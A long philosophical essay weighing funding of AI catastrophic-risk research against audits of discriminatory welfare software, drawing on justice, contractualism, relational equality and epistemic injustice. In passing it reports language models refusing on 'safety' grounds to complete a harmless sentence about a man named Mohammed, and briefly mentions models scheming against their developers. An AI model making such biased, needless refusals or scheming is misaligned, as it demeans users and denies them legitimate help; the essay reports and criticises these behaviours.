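Whether ending a wrong is a duty of justice depends on who is acting. The Dutch tax authority owed it to its victims to stop discriminating and to repay them. A private foundation that pays for an audit of the same software has usually wronged nobody, so its help is beneficence, just as a grant for safety research would be. The argument therefore applies to governments and companies that cause or permit the harm, but not to a donor who chooses safety research over audits.

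Even the regulator's audits would partly protect people whom nobody can name yet, because the software will score new claimants next year. These families resemble the unknown people whom the research might save, except that the state itself would be taking the families' money.

### Does justice come first?

Barrett argues that none of the usual ways of distinguishing duties of justice from duties to do good gives justice automatic priority. States already enforce some duties to do good. They tax people to pay for clean air and national defence, and may do so whether or not anyone has a right to these things. Most people would also think it permissible to force a bystander to pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond.

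Perfect duties can be trivial. Suppose you have promised to meet someone, and on your way a billionaire offers to give a million dollars to effective charities if you stop for a chat. You should probably stop, even though you owe it to the person waiting to be on time and do not owe anyone the chat. They can complain, but you can justify being late. Even Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher who treated rights as limits on the pursuit of good, left open the possibility of an exception for what he called "catastrophic moral horror".

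In the example closest to the regulator's choice, a government can either compensate citizens for injustices to their ancestors or spend the money on institutions that would do vastly more good for other people. Barrett claims that calling the first option "justice" doesn't settle which is right, but doesn't claim that the second is obviously right.

This refutes the premise if "come before" means "always override". It doesn't refute a weaker version, because Barrett's clearest examples set a minor duty of justice against a large good, and wrongly cutting someone's benefits is a more serious injustice than being late for an appointment. Broome's treatment of the farmer suggests that the regulator could fund the research and compensate the families afterwards. But some Dutch families lost their homes, and compensation years later doesn't undo that.

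### When the stakes are very high

Greaves and MacAskill, who defend strong longtermism, argue that the value at stake in the long-run future is so large that other duties usually matter little by comparison. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, calls this the *Stakes Principle*. In the later version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill limit their claim about duties to decisions with "no serious side-constraints", as Wilkinson (2023) notes in *How to neglect the long term*. A side-constraint is a limit on what anyone may do to people for the sake of a good result. Their argument therefore does not justify a welfare agency in keeping money it took wrongly, even to fund safety research.

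Mogensen rejects the principle with an example from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match that will last another hour. Many people think that we must rescue him however many viewers are watching. If the viewers' enjoyment adds up, a large enough audience would make leaving Jones the better outcome overall, but on that view the duty to rescue him would still hold despite the high stakes.

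The example works because each viewer loses so little. Mogensen accepts that it doesn't extend to cases where many lives are at risk, and calls it extremely implausible that saving one known patient should take priority over vaccinating any number of people, even if the vaccine would save billions.

Mogensen's main argument concerns people who don't exist yet. In one example, Hiroko will have a blind child if she conceives now and a sighted child if she waits a year. Mogensen assumes that blindness makes a life somewhat worse, and suggests that waiting would be better but not obligatory, since the blind child would have a good life and could not have had any other. If Hiroko could face this choice over and over, the total value at stake would grow without limit, but she would still have no obligation to wait.

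To explain this, Mogensen borrows the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between a reason's strength to *justify* an act and its strength to *require* one. You may break a lunch date to attempt a very dangerous rescue. You may also stay at home and play video games instead of attempting the rescue, but you may not break the lunch date for that. The chance to save a life at great risk to yourself can therefore justify breaking a promise without requiring you to give up a pleasant afternoon. On the view Mogensen develops, the value of creating good lives works in the same way.

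The view that better future lives can justify a choice without requiring it doesn't fully support the critics' objection. It may leave the regulator free to fund the research even though nobody can demand it, whereas the objection holds that putting the research first is unjust. The view also concerns only lives that our choices bring about, so it doesn't weaken the claims of living people whom a disaster would kill. The high-stakes argument may also suit governments better than individuals, since a regulator has no personal projects to sacrifice for the future. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the case for longtermism is more robust for institutions.

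### Exposing people to a risk as a wrong

Safety advocates' strongest reply is to the premise that lowering a remote risk is only beneficence. Deflecting an asteroid is beneficence because nobody sent it, but AI developers create the danger themselves. A company that trains a system with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone imposes that risk on 8 billion people, hardly any of whom have agreed to it. If a factory owner did this to a town, the residents could demand that he stop, as a matter of right rather than charity.

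Barrett treats the loss of future lives as a matter of beneficence, reasoning that extinction cannot be unjust to people who never exist. But Barrett allows that extinction would severely harm the last generation, which could make preventing it a matter of justice. Justice would then plausibly require only that the risk to living people be tolerable. A safety advocate can accept that limit and argue that a risk of one in 1,000 far exceeds it.

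Lack of consent strengthens the reply. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, discusses a proposal that anyone who takes a risk on behalf of others should follow those people's attitudes to risk, and be cautious if the attitudes are unknown. By that standard, a developer's own willingness to gamble does not justify putting others at risk. Some philosophers have used the same proposal to argue against trying to prevent extinction, because humanity's survival also carries serious risks. The proposal therefore supports the reply only where the danger to living people is the main concern.

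The reply cannot assume that people have a right against every risk. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) imagines a new flight path that would save many passengers a lot of time but expose a remote island's only inhabitant to a tiny chance of being killed by a falling plane. Most people would allow it. Bou-Habib points out that governments build motorways and railways knowing that some people will die on them. A developer's risk is harder to defend if it is much larger than these and the people exposed to it cannot avoid it. Extinction would also leave nobody to compensate. But a company might argue that everyone will gain from its systems, and if the true risk is one in a billion, it has a good case.

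If the risk is intolerable, the developer has a duty of justice to stop creating it, and the state has a duty of justice to make the developer stop. Neither is a duty to fund research, so the reply supports licences and enforceable limits more than it supports the regulator's grant. The reply also doesn't cover a terrorist who engineers a virus with AI's help, unless the developer was negligent in supplying the tool. Where it applies, the four premises no longer establish which cause should come first, because both involve duties of justice.

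### The strongest individual complaint

Some philosophers would favour the families for a different reason. They think nobody should add up small claims to outweigh a large one. On Scanlon's *contractualism*, an act is right if it is permitted by a principle nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of its effect on them, and they may not pool their objections. Someone who must choose compares the complaints one pair at a time and sides with the strongest, so a hundred headaches never outweigh one death.

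Curran applies this idea to AI with a hypothetical case. Arthur, a philanthropist, can either pay for treatment that would almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that a catastrophe kills all 100 million people in a country. It would save 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment, but would improve each person's chance of survival by only five in ten million. Curran concludes that Arthur must treat the patients.

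The result depends on how we adjust complaints for risk. Suppose a man will spend a year in jail because of a false face match unless someone pays for his defence. The same money could instead remove a 0.1% risk of death from AI for everyone alive. Assume a year in jail is as bad as losing a year of life, and a typical person who died would lose 40 years. If we judge complaints ex ante, by each person's prospects, a typical person's expected loss from the AI risk is 0.1% of 40 years, or about 15 days.

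Ex post, a complaint belongs to whoever would die, and its strength depends on how likely it is that someone will. If 8 billion people face independent risks of 0.1%, about 8 million will almost certainly die, and each has a complaint with the full strength of a complaint against death. If the 0.1% risk is instead of a single catastrophe that would kill everyone, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody dies, so each complaint shrinks back to that of losing 15 days of life.

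| Complaint | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Man jailed for a year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Person facing 0.1%, independent risks | 15 days | 40 years |
| Person facing 0.1%, one shared catastrophe | 15 days | 15 days |

A contractualist would therefore free the prisoner rather than prevent the shared catastrophe, even though preventing it would save 8 million lives in expectation. This is the opposite of catastrophe aversion, because deaths that would happen together count for less than the same expected number of scattered deaths.

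However, the view doesn't give priority to preventing every present harm. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a false facial recognition match and held him for about 30 hours. Unless the arrest and its aftermath were as bad for him as losing two weeks of life, the person facing the 0.1% risk has the stronger complaint.

The regulator's research offers each person much less than that. If everyone is equally likely to be among the ten million victims, reducing the chance of disaster by one in 10,000 lowers each person's risk of death by one in eight million, which is worth less than three minutes of life. Ex post, each victim's complaint is worth about a day and a half of life. A family that loses months of income has a stronger complaint on either measure.

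*Partial aggregation* is a less strict theory that lets lesser complaints add up against a greater one if they are serious enough to be relevant to it. Curran tests relevance by asking whether a person may refuse to bear the smaller harm to save someone else from the larger. For example, Harry sees a child choking across a road, and there is a tiny chance that a car will hit Harry if he crosses to help. He must cross, so tiny risks of death are not relevant to a nearly certain death. Arthur must therefore still treat the ten patients.

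The conclusion may differ in the prisoner's case. A 0.1% risk is 2,000 times the reduction that Arthur could buy, and a stranger could reasonably refuse to accept a 0.1% risk of death to spare someone else a year in jail. If so, the 8 billion complaints may add up, and together they would easily outweigh the prisoner's.

Curran aims this argument only at beneficence, so it does little to defend a reckless developer. The state can both free the prisoner and restrict the company, so the people whom the developer endangers are competing with those who would lose from the restriction, not with the prisoner. Investors would have weak complaints, but a dying patient whom an AI-designed drug would have saved would have a very strong one.

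Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, starts from the even stricter view of the philosopher John Taurek, who argued that five deaths are not worse than one, since there is nobody for whom they are worse. Moreno considers a donor choosing between malaria nets and research on AI alignment, and argues that a view like Taurek's favours work on the near to medium term, partly because such work is more likely to make a difference to someone.

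### The price of refusing to add up

The ban on adding up complaints also rules out precautions that nearly everyone supports. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran describes a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing a city of ten million. An engineering project would remove the danger, saving 5,000 lives in expectation, but the same money could instead save Donald, a patient in another city. The contractualist must choose Donald, which Curran concedes is hard to accept.

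One response is to judge a whole programme of precautions together. A government that protects many towns from floods and eruptions can be nearly certain of saving someone eventually, and that person has a full complaint against scrapping the programme. But this reasoning could also justify a useless project because it belongs to a programme that works without it.

The defence is also unlikely to help with AI. Even if 100 projects like the regulator's removed the whole 1% risk, there would still be a 99% chance that they had saved nobody. Someone who put the risk at 70% and thought the projects could remove nearly all of it would give them a nearly 70% chance of saving many lives. Curran accepts that a 70% chance of doing so could be enough under partial aggregation. The dispute over how likely the catastrophe is therefore matters even for a theory that does not multiply lives by probabilities.

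Wilkinson shows what else people must give up if they deny that small chances of helping enormous numbers can ever be better than certain benefits to people now. One of the proofs uses four principles:

- *Anonymity:* swapping who has which life doesn't make an outcome better or worse.
- *Solipsist's Pareto:* if only one person exists, an outcome is at least as good as another exactly when that person is at least as well off in it.
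- *Separability:* the ranking of two options doesn't depend on unrelated events that neither of them affects, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt.
- *Stochastic dominance:* an option is at least as good as another if, for every level of goodness, it is at least as likely to reach that level.

The first three together imply that outcomes are ranked by the sum of some measure of each person's well-being. The measure need not be utilitarian, so a prioritarian could accept this. If stochastic dominance is added, a one-in-1,000 chance of improving the long-run future must sometimes be better than a certain benefit to everyone alive, provided that enough people will live later.

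Another proof proceeds by small steps. It starts from the assumption that a guaranteed benefit to a very large future population is better than a smaller guaranteed benefit to people now. Each step then lowers the probability of the future benefit by a tiny amount and makes the benefit vastly larger. If each step is an improvement, enough steps lead to a one-in-1,000 chance of a future benefit that is better than the guaranteed benefit to people now. Anyone who accepts the starting point but not the conclusion must deny that "better than" carries over from step to step, or say that at some point no increase in the benefit, however great, could make up for a drop of, say, one in a million in its probability.

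These results concern which outcomes and prospects are better, not what people owe each other. They are a serious problem for anyone who, like Taurek, denies that more deaths are worse. Curran can accept all of Wilkinson's principles, grant that funding the research would be better, and still hold that Arthur must treat the ten patients. The volcano case remains a problem for this position because it concerns what a government must do. Curran doubts that any moral theory can both forbid sacrificing one person to spare a crowd some inconvenience and permit work on catastrophic risks.

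## Equal standing and the refusal to compare harms on one scale

Contractualists refuse to add complaints together, but they still measure each one, for example by weighing a year in jail against a 0.1% risk of death. Some critics of AI refuse to measure them too. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a blog post about their paper, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues write that "ethics is about more than doing the math".

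*Relational egalitarianism* gives this complaint a philosophical basis. It is the view that equality is about people standing as equals, without domination or inferior status, not chiefly about shares of goods. A relational egalitarian can argue that treating someone as an inferior is a wrong rather than an amount of lost well-being, so anyone who measures it on the same scale as expected deaths misunderstands what it is.

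### Equality as a relationship

The best-known statement of the view is *What Is the Point of Equality?* by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1999). She criticises "luck egalitarians", who think justice should compensate people for undeserved bad luck, such as being born with little talent. Anderson objects that a state that pays people on these grounds has to certify that their lives or abilities are inferior. She also thinks luck egalitarians overlook goals that egalitarian movements have fought for and that money would not have achieved. Gay people wanted to appear in public without shame or fear of violence, and disabled people wanted public spaces that did not shut them out.

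Anderson holds that two people are equals when each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles the other can accept. She also says a remedy must match the injustice it corrects, because "private satisfactions cannot make up for public oppression".

In *The Practice of Equality*, Samuel Scheffler (2014) also treats equality as an ideal for relationships and denies that this ideal is a version of the distributive view. His model is a good friendship or marriage, in which both people accept that their equally important interests should have equal influence on what they decide together.

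Niko Kolodny (2024), in *The Pecking Order*, a summary of his book, argues that people can object to being placed below someone else in a social hierarchy, as well as to unfair distributions of goods and violations of their natural rights. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny 2025), he imagines a law that announces harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaults on White people than for assaults on Black people. He stipulates that both punishments deter attackers equally well, so the law gives Black people a lower status even though it gives White people no extra protection.

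### Two people who lose the same sum

A similar case shows what a welfare tally can miss. Suppose a benefits office serves 90,000 citizens and 10,000 foreigners. A payment fault that affects only citizens' accounts stops 900 of their payments at random. The office's fraud score adds points for foreign nationality, and because of those points the office wrongly stops payments to 100 foreigners. Maarten, a citizen, and Leyla, a foreigner, each lose €1,200, and neither learns why.

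The office treated Leyla's nationality as a reason to suspect her, while Maarten was just unlucky. But everyone had a 1% chance of losing the same sum, so an auditor who compared the rates of wrongful cuts would find no disparity. If Maarten and Leyla were equally well off beforehand, the utilitarian and both prioritarian formulas also count their losses as equal.

An error that affects a whole group does not necessarily threaten its members' equal standing. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, discusses insurance software that wrongly treats drivers of red cars as accident-prone. Kong regards this as mainly an economic problem, because no lasting social hierarchy places owners of red cars below everyone else. Leyla's case is different if employers, landlords and police also treat foreigners with suspicion.

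Welfarists could reply that being respected is part of well-being, which would make Leyla's loss larger than Maarten's even though she doesn't know about the score. Or they could reply that suspicion usually leads to more searches, refusals and fear, and that people's reaction to Leyla's case is a habit they learned from those consequences. The examples of Kolodny's law and the benefits office are designed to exclude those consequences, but real cases usually have them.

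The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) gives a more ordinary example, in which care-home staff talk to an elderly resident as if to a child. Such treatment can damage people's health, but the entry holds that it would be wrong even if the resident didn't notice and came to no harm. The entry also argues against treating respect as a good to be distributed, since two people who demean each other have equal shares of disrespect but do not relate as equals.

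### Relational accounts of algorithms

Kong applies these ideas to machine learning. Kong thinks most research on fair algorithms is about *allocative harms*, in which a system withholds money or opportunities, rather than *representational harms*, which reinforce a group's low status. Kong's team asked language models from large South Korean companies for a story about an unsolved murder involving a Pakistani and a Canadian, and the models consistently made the Pakistani the culprit. Kong uses a later classification of Anderson's to distinguish hierarchies of *esteem*, in which people despise a group; of *standing*, in which institutions neglect its interests; and of *domination*, in which others hold unaccountable power over it.

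Developers often try to correct representational harms by adjusting the mix of outputs, such as by showing equal numbers of male and female lawyers. Kong thinks this repeats the mistake of treating status as something to distribute. Such repairs can also fail. In an experiment Kong cites, language models completed "John got into the plane to" with harmless phrases such as "fly to Hawaii", but refused on safety grounds to complete the same sentence about Mohammed. The refusal prevented violent text but still implied that Mohammed was suspicious.

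*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examines what happens when many organisations use similar software. Suppose ten employers each reject half of all qualified applicants. All ten will reject about one applicant in 1,000 if they decide independently, but half of the applicants if they use the same program. Applicants average five rejections each in both cases, so counting rejections would not reveal the difference. Citing Anderson, the paper argues that consistent exclusion from work, education and credit risks creating a social hierarchy of esteem or domination.

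Other work draws more radical conclusions. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) proposes that, because no score can satisfy every definition of fairness, reformers should target the social hierarchies behind the data. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (2022) argues that relational equality requires rethinking formal models of welfare and fairness altogether. Naudts (2024) proposes democratic procedures that would let people affected by digital systems express their needs and be heard.

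In *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane defends what she calls relational ethics. She asks researchers to start from human relationships and the people most at risk, to put understanding before prediction, and to recognise that machine learning changes the society it describes. She denies that bias is a departure from some "correct" description. Her main complaint is that researchers reduce messy, changing human behaviour to a single representation.

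A critic could extend that complaint to a regulator who reduces two projects to expected deaths, but the complaint is weaker there. This is because whether a virus has killed someone is unambiguous, while a person's future behavior may be too ambiguous to predict.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong version of the objection to using one scale is that status harms and expected deaths cannot be compared at all. A weaker version is that they can be compared, but a comparison that leaves out status harms is wrong.

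If the strong claim is right and no comparison is possible, the regulator has no basis for ranking either the research or the audits first. Critics who want the audits first therefore need a comparison, or a duty like those in the argument from justice.

The claim is also hard to believe in extreme cases. Kong reports that airport scanners require staff to classify every body as male or female, which triggers needless checks of nonbinary travellers. This is a real status harm, but a government that could either fix the scanners or stop a virus certain to kill ten million people should stop the virus, and few relational egalitarians would call that choice arbitrary. People can rank two things without a common unit, as when they judge that betraying a friend is worse than being late for work.

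Refusing to compare harms makes it harder to spend a budget well. A regulator can decline to state how many wrongful accusations are as bad as one death, but its spending will still imply limits on the answer. If different offices' spending implies different limits, the regulator may prevent fewer deaths and fewer wrongful accusations than it could with the same money. Suppose two offices each have €1 million to spend on either an audit or safety research. The research would prevent one expected death whichever office funded it, but the southern office's audit would protect ten times as many families as the other office's.

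| | Northern office | Southern office | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First plan* | Audit: 10 families spared | Research: 1 death prevented | 10 families, 1 death |
| *Plans swapped* | Research: 1 death prevented | Audit: 100 families spared | 100 families, 1 death |

Swapping the plans spares 90 more families without causing any more deaths. An agency that compared the two harms at one consistent rate would not have chosen the first plan, whatever the rate was. This gives people who care about equal standing a reason to want a consistent rate, though it doesn't prove that a correct one exists.

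### Status harms come in degrees

Relational egalitarians already compare status harms with one another. Kolodny's theory includes "tempering factors", which make an inequality of power, authority or regard less objectionable or not objectionable at all. According to Wilson's (2024) review of Kolodny's book, *The Pecking Order*, it matters whether the inequality is brief, whether people can escape it and how much of their lives it covers. The Dutch benefits scandal was severe by these tests, because the tax authority had power over families for years and they could not take their claims to another office. A biased photo app is much less serious, because people can delete it.

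Domination may also be impossible to eliminate. Wilson reports Kolodny's argument that other people, at least if they act together, will always have the power to interfere with anyone's choices. Kolodny concludes that the ideal should be the absence of subordination rather than of domination. The republican philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) answers this proposal in *Domination and Subordination*. But hierarchies of status may be just as hard to remove completely. Threet, in *Relational Egalitarianism and Emergent Social Inequalities*, argues that they can arise from ordinary choices made without malice, and that a liberal state may be unable to eliminate them without giving up its commitment to personal freedom.

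Kong and Anderson reply that esteem and standing exist between people, so nobody can divide them. That is a good reason not to treat them as goods to distribute, but it doesn't show that they lack degrees, since a friendship can't be divided either and can still be more or less close.

### Survival as a condition of standing

Anderson's own theory gives a government reason to prevent disasters. She holds that people can act as equal citizens only if they can function as human beings, which requires food, shelter and medical care. In a footnote she adds that we have humanitarian obligations to everyone, including to relieve famine and disease. Someone who dies in an engineered pandemic can no longer relate to anyone as an equal.

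This argument shows that survival matters to relational egalitarians, but not that it always comes first. People must also be alive to vote, yet hardly anyone would abolish elections to reduce each citizen's risk of death by one in eight million. Nor does death always violate a person's equal standing. Someone killed by a meteorite hasn't been made inferior to anyone else, but people who impose a danger on others without giving them a say may be dominating them.

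### Standing that may not be traded away

Relational egalitarians can accept all this and still set limits. Anderson's theory guarantees everyone the means to stand as an equal throughout their lives. This requires strict equality in some respects, such as votes, but in others people need only enough to stand as equals. For example, an American citizen needs to be able to read but doesn't need a doctorate. People may not sell these guarantees, so a contract that makes someone a slave is void even if that person agreed to it. A benefits office therefore could not buy the right to treat Leyla as a suspect, even at a price she would accept.

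A government could fund the guarantee before anything else. If bringing everyone up to the threshold cost €30 million of a €100 million budget, officials would spend that first and compare projects only for the remaining €70 million. But the guarantee also covers the means of survival, so a serious chance of a catastrophe within people's lifetimes threatens it as much as a biased score does. Officials would therefore have to compare the two within the first €30 million. Meeting the threshold may also cost more than the whole budget, especially if nobody may be dominated even slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as an open question whether people should be equally free from domination or just sufficiently so.

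The limit works better as a restriction on what officials may do. Anderson writes that nothing can justify dominating or demeaning people except just punishment and defence against violence. This would forbid a government from trying to prevent bioterrorism by scoring every foreign-born biologist as a suspect, even if officials claimed the exception for defence, because almost all of those biologists threaten nobody. Obeying the restriction needn't take money from research. The benefits office can remove nationality from its fraud score immediately, without waiting for an audit. An audit is still useful for finding less obvious bias, such as a score that uses postcodes in place of nationality.

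### How much the weak claim could change

The weak claim passes these tests, and it can affect the regulator's original choice between sparing 2,000 families a wrongful cut and preventing 1,000 expected deaths. If each person who dies would otherwise have lived another 40 years, the research saves 40,000 years of life. For the audits to do as much good, each wrongful cut, including the insult, would have to be as bad as losing 20 years of life. That might be true for a family that loses its home and children, but not for most families.

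However, a score that marks foreigners as suspect lowers the status of all of them, including those whose payments never stop. If the audits ended that treatment for 100,000 people, they would do as much good as the research if the harm to each person were as bad as losing about five months of life. If the research were also a hundred times less effective than its supporters believe, a day and a half would be enough. A relational egalitarian can use these figures to test how serious the wrong would have to be without thinking that it consists of lost time.

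## Who gets to rank the risks

Even if a regulator weighs wrongful accusations against expected deaths at one consistent rate, someone has to choose that rate. Some critics object mainly to who makes that choice. The people who build AI or fund research on it decide which dangers matter most, and the people AI has already harmed have little say. This may be unfair even if the ranking is right. The ranking may also be wrong, because the people left out know things the decision-makers don't.

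### Being believed and being understood

The vocabulary for the complaint about fairness comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Fricker describes two forms of *epistemic injustice*, which means wronging people as knowers.

In *testimonial injustice*, a hearer believes a speaker less than they should because of prejudice about who the speaker is. Fricker's example is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whose jury disbelieves him because he is Black. In *hermeneutical injustice*, people struggle to understand or explain what is happening to them because their society has no concept for it, and people like them have had little say in which concepts it develops. Carmita Wood left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s to escape a professor who kept groping her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could say only that she had left for personal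 reasons, and officials refused her claim. The women who took up her case named the problem "sexual harassment".

The Dutch benefits scandal probably involved testimonial injustice. Foreign nationality raised a parent's risk score, and a high score gave officials a reason to doubt an honest explanation. The scandal is a less clear case of hermeneutical injustice, because the parents mainly lacked information about the score rather than a concept for what was happening to them.

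The complaint about accuracy draws on *standpoint theory*, which the philosopher Sandra Harding and the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins helped develop. According to this theory, people who live under an injustice can, with reflection, see what others miss, though neither Harding nor Collins thought that oppression automatically makes anyone right. Collins wrote about Black women who worked as servants in White households. They saw these families up close but never belonged to them, so they had little reason to accept the families' flattering picture of themselves. Harding advised all researchers, including privileged ones, to start their questions from the lives of marginalised people.

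This modest form of the theory is easy to believe. A benefit claimant may know that the office's letters regularly arrive after the deadline for replying. An engineer who has only the case files sees a claimant who ignored a letter, and may train the software to treat a missing reply as a sign of fraud.

### How the safety field formed

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, first circulated in 2023, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They trace its founding ideas to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. The Future Fund, a grant-maker tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, helped these ideas spread in 2022 through large grants. It dissolved after FTX went bankrupt that year.

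Ahmed and colleagues say four practices sustain the community: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. César Valenzuela and Jacqueline Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, add details from a talk Ahmed gave at Stanford. On one forum, which works much like a journal, moderators decide who is expert enough to contribute. Much of the research comes from AI companies or from nonprofits that effective altruists fund. Valenzuela and Harding call the community remarkably well organised, but they see a risk that its members, being alike, will shut others out of the conversation.

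*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that the boundaries of a discipline also affect which researchers the public treats as experts and which ones politicians consult. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had briefly led the White House science office, argued in their 2023 *Science* editorial "AI safety on whose terms?" that a technology's safety depends on institutions and power as well as technical design. They also argued that no group of experts should decide alone which risks count.

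AI companies rank risks in their safety frameworks, which list the dangers that require them to add safeguards or hold back a model. According to *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for racial discrimination. But under Nvidia's framework, "unlawful discrimination at scale" triggers a review by an ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes.

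Carmita Wood had no term for the sexual harassment she experienced, whereas victims of a biased system already have the word "discrimination" and laws against it. But in most companies, calling a problem "discrimination" does not trigger the safeguards that calling it a "safety" problem does.

### The *Whose Safety?* study

Silva and Oduro's November 2026 study is the largest test of whether safety research overlooks racial harm. It covers 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences, four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. A language model screened each title and abstract for likely safety and ethics papers, and a more detailed second reading confirmed 2,182 as safety and 4,226 as ethics.

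The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). That was slightly more than the 1,213 ethics papers, whose share had stayed roughly the same. The two kinds of paper differ sharply in what they study and what evidence they use.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
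| Include human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Include audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Mention race | 0.4% (8 papers) | 10.5% (442 papers) |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 | 1.8% (77 papers) |

Six of the eight safety papers that mention race do so only when describing a dataset. Of the other two, one presents a method for examining image generators and applies it to bias, and the other draws on Indigenous thought to discuss the control of advanced AI.

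Silva and Oduro interpret these results using the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that the modern West treats one kind of person, the White bourgeois man, as if he were humanity itself. On their reading, a harm counts as a catastrophe if it would reach him and as bias if it mostly reaches others. They also found papers showing that filters for toxic language, and the training that makes models behave well, can harm speakers of African American English, but even these papers present the problem as one of ethics. Only three of the 254 papers that focus on race describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

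Silva and Oduro told the language model to classify research on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a frontier safety problem. They acknowledge that this makes the finding that race research is ethics research "partly true by construction", and they say they don't rest their argument on it. They rely instead on how often safety papers mention race, the words researchers use for racial harm and where race research appears.

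The count of safety papers that mention race has the same problem. Suppose 100 papers study how to train models to refuse dangerous requests, and ten of them also examine whether the models refuse Black users more often. If the rule classifies those ten as ethics papers, none of the remaining 90 safety papers mentions race, even though a tenth of the original 100 did. The figure of 8 in 2,182 is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

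The vocabulary is better evidence, because the model recorded it separately from the classification. Research on race is also concentrated in the ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers but 55% of those that focus on race. The four machine-learning conferences published only 30 such papers among nearly 53,000. These figures show that race is a rare topic in machine learning generally, but they don't show that safety researchers avoid it more than their colleagues do.

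The definition of safety is also narrow. Silva and Oduro chose it because companies' frameworks use it. Their model classed as safety only 27% of the 1,882 papers given that label in another study, which covered many of the same conferences. The difference arose mainly because their model counted general work on reliability separately. A second language model's labels matched the first's on 96% of the papers about race, so the labels are fairly consistent, but both models used only titles and abstracts.

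Catastrophe is almost as rare a subject in these papers as race. Only 28 of the 2,182 deal mainly with biological weapons, tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming by models or ways of controlling models that may be working against their developers. Almost three quarters are about how models work internally, how attackers can break them or how to train them to behave. A paper on how a model does arithmetic, for example, has little reason to mention either race or pandemics. Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake" rather than severity, but they can't establish this from their data because they did not measure how severe any of the harms were.

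### The same gap in AI ethics

Silva and Oduro also say that AI ethics has inherited from Western philosophy a habit of looking for universal answers to speculative questions. They argue that its remedies often fail because researchers misunderstand how technology affects people in practice. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, 137 refer only to "racial or ethnic minorities" without naming specific communities.

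Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) had earlier found a similar gap. For *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, they read the main parts of 526 papers from the two leading ethics conferences, from 2018 to 2021. Of these papers, 40% did not mention unequal effects on any group, and another 31% mentioned them only weakly, perhaps in passing. But the share that did not mention them fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021.

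Birhane and colleagues examined papers that used data on COMPAS, the program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In many of these papers, researchers tried to make the scores fairer without asking why police arrest some groups more often or what would help people after prison. A defendant might have put those questions first. Researchers can therefore study racial bias and still leave out the knowledge that standpoint theorists value. So moving money from safety research to ethics research would not by itself give the people harmed a voice.

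### What wider participation would change

One argument for listening to more people comes from AI safety research itself. The computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, when a system optimises only some of the things its user cares about, the result eventually becomes arbitrarily bad for the user, because the system takes resources from whatever nobody measures. At the Stanford workshop, Hadfield-Menell replaced the single user in this analysis with several people who care about different things.

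Suppose a company has 90 hours of engineering time and spends 30 each on a chatbot's speed, its accuracy in standard English and its handling of dialect. Managers then start to reward only speed and accuracy, so the engineers spend 45 hours on each and none on dialect. The chatbot now serves dialect speakers worse than it did before. The proof assumes that the things people care about are independent. If work on accuracy also helped with dialect, the company might avoid this result.

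AI companies have tried modest forms of participation. Valenzuela and Harding describe a Google DeepMind project that held focus groups with women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latino Americans. The rules these groups wanted for a language model differed in important ways from the rules developers had written. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules and vote on them. A model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on the company's and showed slightly less bias.

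In Anthropic's project, the researchers kept only the rules that enough people agreed on, and some people at the workshop worried that this would favour the majority. For example, if a rule needs 60% support and is backed by everyone in a minority that makes up 15% of the population and by half of everyone else, it gets 57.5% and fails. The researchers also decided whom to invite and how to turn opinions into rules. Both projects were about how a chatbot should behave, and participants weren't asked to rank bias against extinction, so the results don't show whether wider participation would move present harms up the list.

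Marie-Therese Png, an Oxford researcher who spoke at the workshop, wanted participation to be global, because the industry depends on cheap labour in poorer countries that have little say in assessing its risks. She also asked how to keep long consultations from delaying justice.

### What experience can't settle

Defenders of work on catastrophe can accept most of standpoint theory and still doubt that it favours present harms. Someone ruined by a fraud score knows a lot about fraud scores but has no special insight into whether an AI system could help someone design a virus, because no such disaster has happened. But safety researchers haven't lived through one either, so by this argument nobody has special authority on that risk.

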